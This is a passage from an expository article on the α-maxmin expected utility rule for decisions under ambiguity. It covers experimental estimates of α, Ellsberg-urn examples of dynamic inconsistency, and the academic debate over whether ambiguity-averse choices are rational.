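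Most experimenters observe only forced choices. To identify α from these, they commonly assume that subjects consider every distribution compatible with what they have been told, which leaves α as the only unknown. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) made this assumption in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, using a deck of cards in which a known fraction R was red and the rest were black or white in unknown proportions.

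The experiment estimated two values of R for each subject. At the first, r₁, the subject is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black; at the second, r₂, between betting on black-or-white and betting on red-or-white. Three choices, each depending on the previous answer, placed each value in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2.

Expected utility requires r₁ = r₂, and someone who considers black and white equally likely has both at 1/3. If every mixture is possible, α-MEU gives

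r₁ = (1 − α)/(2 − α) and r₂ = α/(1 + α).

These formulas convert the original notation, which puts the weight on the best case. With α = 3/4 the two values are 1/5 and 3/7, and with α = 1 they are 0 and 1/2. Since the only outcomes are winning and losing, attitudes to risk don't affect the estimates.

Binmore and colleagues ran one laboratory version at Harvard and two at University College London, the first of which had 76 subjects. Each subject made 24 choices, two of which were played for money. The team expected to find plenty of ambiguity aversion and to explain it with an α above 1/2. Instead, about a third of the observations fell in the four cells, out of 64, around r₁ = r₂ = 1/3, compared with the 6% or so expected from random answers. The data fit well with a statistical model in which subjects start from roughly equal probabilities and make errors. The errors in the model have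 a modest bias, with subjects following a baseline preference for the clear bet 90% of the time and one for the ambiguous bet 80% of the time.

The design may have kept measured ambiguity aversion low. Subjects watched the experimenters count out and shuffle a practice deck, which gave them less reason to suspect a trick. Someone who suspects the deck is stacked has good reason to bet on red whatever their attitude to ambiguity. The criterion was also stricter than in some other studies, because it required aversion in two related comparisons rather than one.

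The two comparisons produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with a constant α. Any α above 1/2 puts r₁ below 1/3 and r₂ above 1/3. In the third version, 73% of the estimates of r₁ were below 1/3, but only 48% of the estimates of r₂ were above 1/3. Binmore and colleagues conjecture that some subjects don't notice that black-or-white has a known chance, since each colour has an unknown chance on its own. If so, the description of a bet affects how ambiguous it seems, which the α-maxmin rule doesn't allow for.

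These results are strong evidence against a high α combined with the full set of mixtures, but weaker evidence about α itself. A pure maxmin agent who thinks that between 45% and 55% of the non-red cards are black has r₁ ≈ 0.31 and r₂ ≈ 0.35, the same values as someone with α = 0.55 and the full set. Both values fall in the four central cells, so this agent's choices would count as evidence for equal probabilities, even though the agent has the most extreme attitude the rule allows.

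### Portfolios of three assets

Portfolio choices provide more data per person. In an experiment that David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv published in 2014, 154 subjects each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at prices that changed every round. Each account paid out in a different one of three states. Subjects knew that state 2 had a 1/3 chance, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between states 1 and 3.

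Equal holdings in accounts 1 and 3 remove all exposure to the unknown split. If every split is possible, an agent with α above 1/2 and a concave utility function will hold equal amounts whenever the ratio of the two prices is between (1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α). With α = 0.6, the agent holds equal amounts whenever neither account costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other. An expected utility maximiser with a smooth, concave utility function who thinks the two states are equally likely holds equal amounts only when the prices are equal.

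Ahn and co-authors estimated parameters for each subject under specific assumptions about utility. They could not reject SEU for a majority of subjects, and most of the others showed significant ambiguity aversion or seeking, or general pessimism or optimism. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) with almost no assumptions about utility. They calculated an efficiency score for each model. A score of 0.9 means that a subject's choices fit the model if we allow the subject to waste up to 10% of each budget.

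Under SEU, 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 39.6% under α-MEU. Some improvement was inevitable, because SEU is the special case of α-MEU with α = 1/2 in this experiment. A fairer comparison is with probabilistic sophistication, in which the agent treats the three states as equally likely and prefers better distributions of payoffs to worse ones, but need not maximise expected utility. Under this model, 44.8% of subjects scored above 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, α-MEU did better, with 83.1% against 76.6%. α-MEU fit better for 42.9% of subjects and probabilistic sophistication for 44.8%, and the rest were tied.

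α-MEU describes some people much better than SEU does, which is not visible in the averages. One subject, who bought nearly equal amounts of accounts 1 and 3 in almost every round, scored 0.660 under SEU and 0.852 under α-MEU. Across the whole sample, the best-fitting values of α were concentrated just above 1/2.

Another candidate is the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent assigns probabilities to the priors themselves and averages a transformed version of the expected utility under each. A concave transformation expresses ambiguity aversion. The model predicts equal holdings only at isolated prices, whereas α-MEU predicts them over a whole range. Dembo and colleagues did not test it directly, because its transformation and utility function can't be separated without further assumptions. They did calculate that at most 68.2% of subjects could score above 0.9 under some model in a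 broad class that includes both the smooth model and α-MEU. The smooth model could therefore outperform α-MEU, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it does.

Dembo and colleagues acknowledge that α and the set of priors can't be separately identified here. Let w be the width of the subject's set as a fraction of the widest set the information allows. If the set treats the two unknown states symmetrically, the portfolio choices, like the card bets, depend only on (2α − 1)w. An estimate of α = 0.55 that assumes w = 1 therefore fits the same choices as α = 0.75 with w = 0.2, or α = 1 with w = 0.1. Estimates just above 1/2 show that ambiguity has a small effect on the typical subject's choices, but not whether the subject minds ambiguity only slightly or perceives very little of it.

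### Estimating the set as well

One can try to estimate w along with α by assuming a shape for the set. A convenient choice is Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant's copy of the set of all distributions, shrunk towards a central one. Let δ be the size of the copy, from 0 to 1. A bet on an event with central probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, is then worth as much as a known chance of

m(p) = (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − α).

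Asking about events of different likelihood separates α from δ. Suppose someone treats a bet with p = 0.1 as equivalent to a known chance of 0.18, and one with p = 0.9 as equivalent to a known chance of 0.66. The line through these two points has slope 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, which equals 1 − δ, so δ = 0.4. Its intercept is 0.12, which equals δ(1 − α), so α = 0.7.

However, the separation depends on the assumed shape. If the central distribution gives every state a positive probability, Frick and colleagues' theorem implies that a somewhat lower α with a larger set of a different shape fits the same answers. With three or more states, only the shape assumption rules out this larger set, which is not a shrunken copy of the set of all distributions. The method also needs the central probabilities, which are easy to justify for an urn with symmetric colours but much harder to justify for stock prices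 or the weather.

Applied work often takes the set of priors as given. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a public planner considers every distribution of total losses compatible with known individual risks.

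## Is it irrational to follow the rule instead of maximising expected utility?

The α-maxmin rule gives a complete, transitive and monotone ranking, as the standard theory requires, but it violates independence and therefore Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes when an event does not occur, the choice between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does. Most people violate the principle when betting on Ellsberg's urn, because making yellow a winning colour in both bets changes which bet they prefer.

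Savage's theorem doesn't show that these people are making a mistake, since someone who rejects the sure-thing principle can accept the proof without accepting the conclusion. The dispute is about whether rationality requires that principle. One could defend it as obvious, or try to derive it from the idea that rational people choose suitable means to their ends. For the second approach, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond, which shows that people who don't maximise expected utility will, over time, either be inconsistent or let something besides the consequences of their options affect their choices.

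Other rules that use sets of priors violate different axioms. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe two that satisfy independence. Bewley's rule, like unambiguous preference, ranks one act at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, so it leaves many pairs of acts unranked. "Justifiable preferences" require this under only one prior, so they rank every pair, but the ranking can be intransitive. Arguments about whether a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of acts therefore bear on Bewley's rule but not on α-MEU, which ranks every pair.

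### A change of plan

Suppose Ann follows α-MEU with α = 3/4 and thinks the sixty blue and yellow balls could be split in any way. She values a bet on blue or yellow at 0.67 and a bet on red or yellow at 0.50, so she plans to take the first. But before she chooses, someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet.

If the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is now somewhere between 1/3, if all sixty balls are blue, and 1, if none are. Updating prior by prior, Ann values a bet on red at 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.50. The chance of blue is between 0 and 2/3, so she values a bet on blue at 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.17. She therefore abandons her plan and bets on red. Her choices now amount to a bet on red or yellow, which she valued at only 0.50 at the start. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 0.17 not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

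Agents who seek ambiguity have a similar problem. Bob, with α = 1/4, values a plain bet on blue at 0.50 and one on red at 0.33. When he hears that the ball isn't yellow, the values become 0.50 and 0.83, so he too switches to red. The problem remains even at α = 1/2. Before the news, such an agent bets on this urn as if the three colours were equally likely. Afterwards the agent values red at 0.67 and blue at 0.33, while an expected utility maximiser with those beliefs would value both at 0.50. If the prize on blue is slightly larger, the agent plans to bet on blue but switches to red after the news.

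Changing how Ann updates doesn't solve the problem if she considers only what can still happen. Beforehand, she preferred blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, but red to blue. Once she has ruled out yellow, both choices are between blue and red, so whichever colour she now prefers, she has to abandon one of her two plans.

She can even regret learning something unrelated to the urn. Suppose she will bet on blue if a fair coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This gives her a known 1/3 chance of winning, so she prefers it to a sure 0.25. Once she sees the coin, whichever way it lands, she has a bet on a single colour, worth 0.17 to her, so she would rather have the sure 0.25. The coin toss gives no information about the balls, so an ordinary updating rule would leave her priors about them unchanged.

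### Should Ann be embarrassed?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude from cases like these that Ellsberg's choices are not rational. Their test, borrowed from Gilboa and Schmeidler, is whether people would regret a choice after seeing it analysed, without any new information. The working version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), goes through the ways an ambiguity-averse person might respond to the conflict. Its examples use maxmin, but they also apply to Ann.

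If she is naive, she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Suppose she can have the bet on red or yellow for free, or pay a small fee for a deal in which she wins on yellow and otherwise picks a colour after the news. She pays, intending to pick blue, and then picks red. She ends up with the bet she could have had for free, minus the fee, so she is worse off in every state.

If she is sophisticated, she foresees the change and avoids the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data. They find this especially odd because a lack of reliable information was the reason for introducing ambiguity.

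Ann could also stick to her original plan, but then she seems to care about sunk costs. Suppose the prize is $10, utility is proportional to money, and she can pay in advance to win on yellow as well. If the price is below $3.33, she pays and, on hearing that the ball isn't yellow, bets on blue. If it is higher, she doesn't pay and bets on red. By the second choice, any money she paid is gone and yellow is impossible, so she faces the same two bets in both cases.

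Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that the price doesn't matter. Even if winning on yellow were free, Ann would still choose differently depending on whether she would have won on yellow. He also thinks a theorist faces a trade-off and can have any two of the following in full: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people carry out. Ellsberg's choices rule out having all three.

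Siniscalchi agrees that naive choice is irrational, because it can leave people with less in every state, but he defends the sophisticated Ann. In his view, she pays to refuse the news because refusing commits her to her plan, not because she is averse to information. If she could commit to any plan in advance, information could never harm her, since one possible plan is to ignore it.

He changes the example to separate the two effects. Suppose that without the news Ann can choose only between a bet on red or yellow, worth 0.50, and a bet on blue, worth 0.17. With the news she can choose separately for each case, so she could make a bet on blue or yellow, worth 0.67. The news would be worth 0.17 to her if she could commit. Since she can't, she will pick red when the ball isn't yellow, so she gets 0.50 with or without the news.

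Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that smokers who flush away their cigarettes have a craving they can't reason away, whereas Ann can revise the way of thinking that causes her difficulty. Siniscalchi answers that we should assume she has already reconsidered her preferences and decided to keep them. If so, critics who call her preferences embarrassing are only expressing their own tastes.

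This is a good defence of Ann's coherence, but it assumes that she understands these consequences and is still ambiguity averse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that people who understood them would stop being ambiguity averse, and we can't refute that prediction by assuming the opposite about Ann. Siniscalchi himself ends by asking for more evidence on how people behave when ambiguous choices unfold over time.

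The same argument applies to artificial agents, though a program that could rewrite its own decision procedure might be able to commit to a plan more easily than a person can. Ann's problem would give it a reason to commit, but not necessarily a reason to become an expected utility maximiser. It could use α-MEU once, to choose a plan for every piece of news it might receive, and then carry out that plan.

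### Keeping to the plan

People can try to do this too. Ann would bet on blue after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, because this is part of a plan with a known 2/3 chance of success. She would no longer need to avoid the news. But it is hard to explain why she should still bet on blue when yellow, which removed the ambiguity from her original bet, is no longer possible.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed changing how the agent updates, so that her new preferences agree with her plan. The same news can then lead to different beliefs, depending on what she had planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein work this out for a maxmin agent who planned to win on blue or yellow. Before updating, she discards every prior that gives blue a chance below 1/6. After the news, the chance of blue ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, and she is willing to bet on it. If she had planned to bet on red alone, she would not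 have needed to discard any priors, and the range would have been 0 to 2/3.

Siniscalchi shares this worry and gives a sharper example. An urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 blue ones. A maxmin agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow, then bets on red or blue. If yellow would have paid a prize and the agent had planned to bet on blue, one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keeps only the prior that makes all the colours equally likely, so the ambiguity disappears. If yellow would have paid nothing, the rule keeps every prior. Perceived ambiguity therefore depends on a prize that the agent can no longer win, although it is supposed to reflect the agent's information.

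Ann could avoid distorting her beliefs by admitting that blue now looks worse and betting on it anyway because that was her plan. She would still bet differently from someone who has the same information but never had a chance to win on yellow, which makes no sense to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. But it is less strange if Ann wanted the known 2/3 chance of winning, because that chance belongs to the plan as a whole and she would lose it by switching.

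### Building consistency into the model

Another approach is to prevent the conflict. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin agents carry out their plans if their set of priors is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the news with any other prior's probabilities given the news always produces a prior in the set.

Ann's set fails this condition for news about yellow. Under one of her priors, all sixty unknown balls are yellow, so the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Under another, they are all blue, so the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying these chances gives red a chance of 1/9, although Ann knows that it is 1/3.

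One can make the set rectangular by adding all such combinations. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) defines the result as the set's rectangular hull. In the hull for Ann's urn, the chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. A maxmin agent who used it would value the bet on blue or yellow at 0 and the bet on red or yellow at 1/3. The agent now makes consistent plans, but no longer makes one of the two Ellsberg choices and ignores the known number of red balls. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) also shows that the method can't work in every game, even when the players never forget anything.

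For values of α between 0 and 1, a rectangular set of priors doesn't guarantee that Ann will follow her plan. Suppose the chance of an event E could be anything from 0 to 1, and Ann gets 0.5 if E doesn't occur. If E occurs, she can choose either a sure 0.24 or a bet whose chance of winning 1 could also be anything from 0 to 1. Once E has occurred, she values the bet at 0.25 and takes it. Beforehand, the plan to take the bet has an expected utility between 0 and 1, so she values it at 0.25. The plan to take the sure amount has an expected utility between 0.24 and 0.5, so she values it at about 0.31. She therefore plans to take the sure amount but takes the bet once E occurs, even though her set of priors is rectangular.

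A more direct remedy is to apply α-MEU to one period at a time and work backwards. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* attributes a continuous-time version of this recursive model to Beissner, Lin and Riedel (2020). The recursive approach removes the inconsistency but can have a drawback, as the urn example shows. If Ann first learns whether the ball is yellow, she values the later bets on blue and red at 0.17 and 0.50, as before. She then applies the rule to the chance of yellow, which is between 0 and 2/3, and values blue-or-yellow at 0.31 and red-or-yellow at 0.58.

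Ann now prefers red-or-yellow from the start, so she never changes her mind. But she values a known 2/3 chance at 0.31 only because the news arrives in two steps. If she learned the colour all at once, the same bet would be worth 0.67, so she would still pay up to 0.08 to avoid the early news.

*Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* accepts the inconsistency and treats the investor at different times as different players in a game. The investor follows a strategy that no later self has a reason to abandon, as a sophisticated Ann would. The resulting asset prices are the same as if the investor perceived no ambiguity and believed one particular, usually more pessimistic, model of economic growth. This makes the rule usable in finance, but it doesn't answer the charge of irrationality, because the strategy is never the best one by the investor's own standards.

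### Coherent beliefs and justified beliefs

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that obeying the sure-thing principle has drawbacks, just as violating it does. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to give all newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official could satisfy Savage's axioms by making up probabilities, but could hardly justify the decision to bereaved parents on that basis.

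Coherence alone is also a weak standard. Someone who ignores all the evidence and is certain that smoking is harmless can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Gilboa and colleagues think that rationality requires both coherence and justified beliefs, and that when these conflict there may be no perfectly rational choice. A decision-maker can then either leave some options unranked and rely on a default, or rank every option and give up the sure-thing principle.

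They don't think the axioms are equally compelling in every problem. Suppose people prefer betting on an urn with known contents to betting on a separate urn with unknown contents. Showing that this preference violates the sure-thing principle requires inventing states that combine a draw from each urn, and the bettors will never observe such a state because they draw from only one urn. In Ann's urn, the relevant event is that the ball is yellow, which is a natural part of the problem and which she can check. This defence of ambiguity aversion is therefore weakest for Ann's urn, the example its critics use. It is stronger for the vaccine, where nobody will find out what the rejected policy would have done.

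The argument also supports sets of priors more than it supports α-MEU. A person who finds a probability of 62% arbitrary may feel the same about an α of 0.75. Even if α is a taste, like risk aversion, and needs no evidence, the limits of the set of priors do need evidence, which will often be as scarce as the evidence for a single probability. Nehring, commenting on the same exchange, argues that rational people should seek robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. Which choices are robust depends on the available options, so he allows violations of the usual consistency conditions. If one insists on those conditions, he regards ambiguity aversion as only "semi-rational".

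Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that Ellsberg's subjects were weighing any such considerations. In everyday life, people who offer bets often know more than we do or can influence the odds, so wariness is sensible. They suggest that subjects carry this habit into laboratories where nobody is trying to cheat them. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects, in several countries, are making this mistake. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve took steps to reduce suspicion in their card experiment and found little ambiguity aversion, which gives the suggestion some support. But wariness can't explain why people sometimes prefer the vaguer bet, and that preference is one of the main reasons for using α-MEU instead of maxmin.

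### Looking only at the extremes

Letting α be below 1 also answers some objections to maxmin. If an event's chance could be anything from 0 to 1, a maxmin agent won't bet on either side of it, even at a billion to one. If Ann's utility is proportional to money, she will bet on either side at anything better than 3 to 1. She also doesn't act as if an enemy were choosing the probabilities, since she gives a quarter of the weight to the best case. But that weight stays the same however often things turn out well, and experience can affect her choices only by changing her set of priors.

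Lowering α doesn't answer the complaint that the rule is cautious in an arbitrary way, because α-MEU is the same as expected utility for any α when the probabilities are known. Ann may turn down a mildly vague bet and then accept one with a 99% chance of a terrible loss because the prize is large enough. This is a problem for anyone who adopts the rule to avoid disasters. Such caution belongs in the utility function, which can make large losses count for more, though no utility function can produce Ellsberg's choices on its own.

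Another objection applies whatever α is. Suppose there are 100 states and Ann considers every distribution over them. One act wins in 99 states and another wins in only one of those 99. Each act is certain to win under some distributions and certain to lose under others, so both are worth 1 − α. Ann is indifferent between them, although the first act wins whenever the second does and in 98 other states.

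The tie ignores 98 additional ways of winning. This isn't justified by the argument that, when one knows nothing about the states, counting them is meaningless because a different description could split one into many. A better defence of the rule is that Ann shouldn't use every distribution. If she uses Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant's copy of the full set, shrunk halfway towards the uniform distribution, and α = 3/4, the act that wins in 99 states is worth 0.62 and the other 0.13.

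More generally, if every prior in a closed set gives every state a positive probability, an act that is better than another in some state and worse in none always has a higher value. The set need not be centred on the uniform distribution, but Ann has to decide how improbable each state can be, and she may have no evidence for that either.
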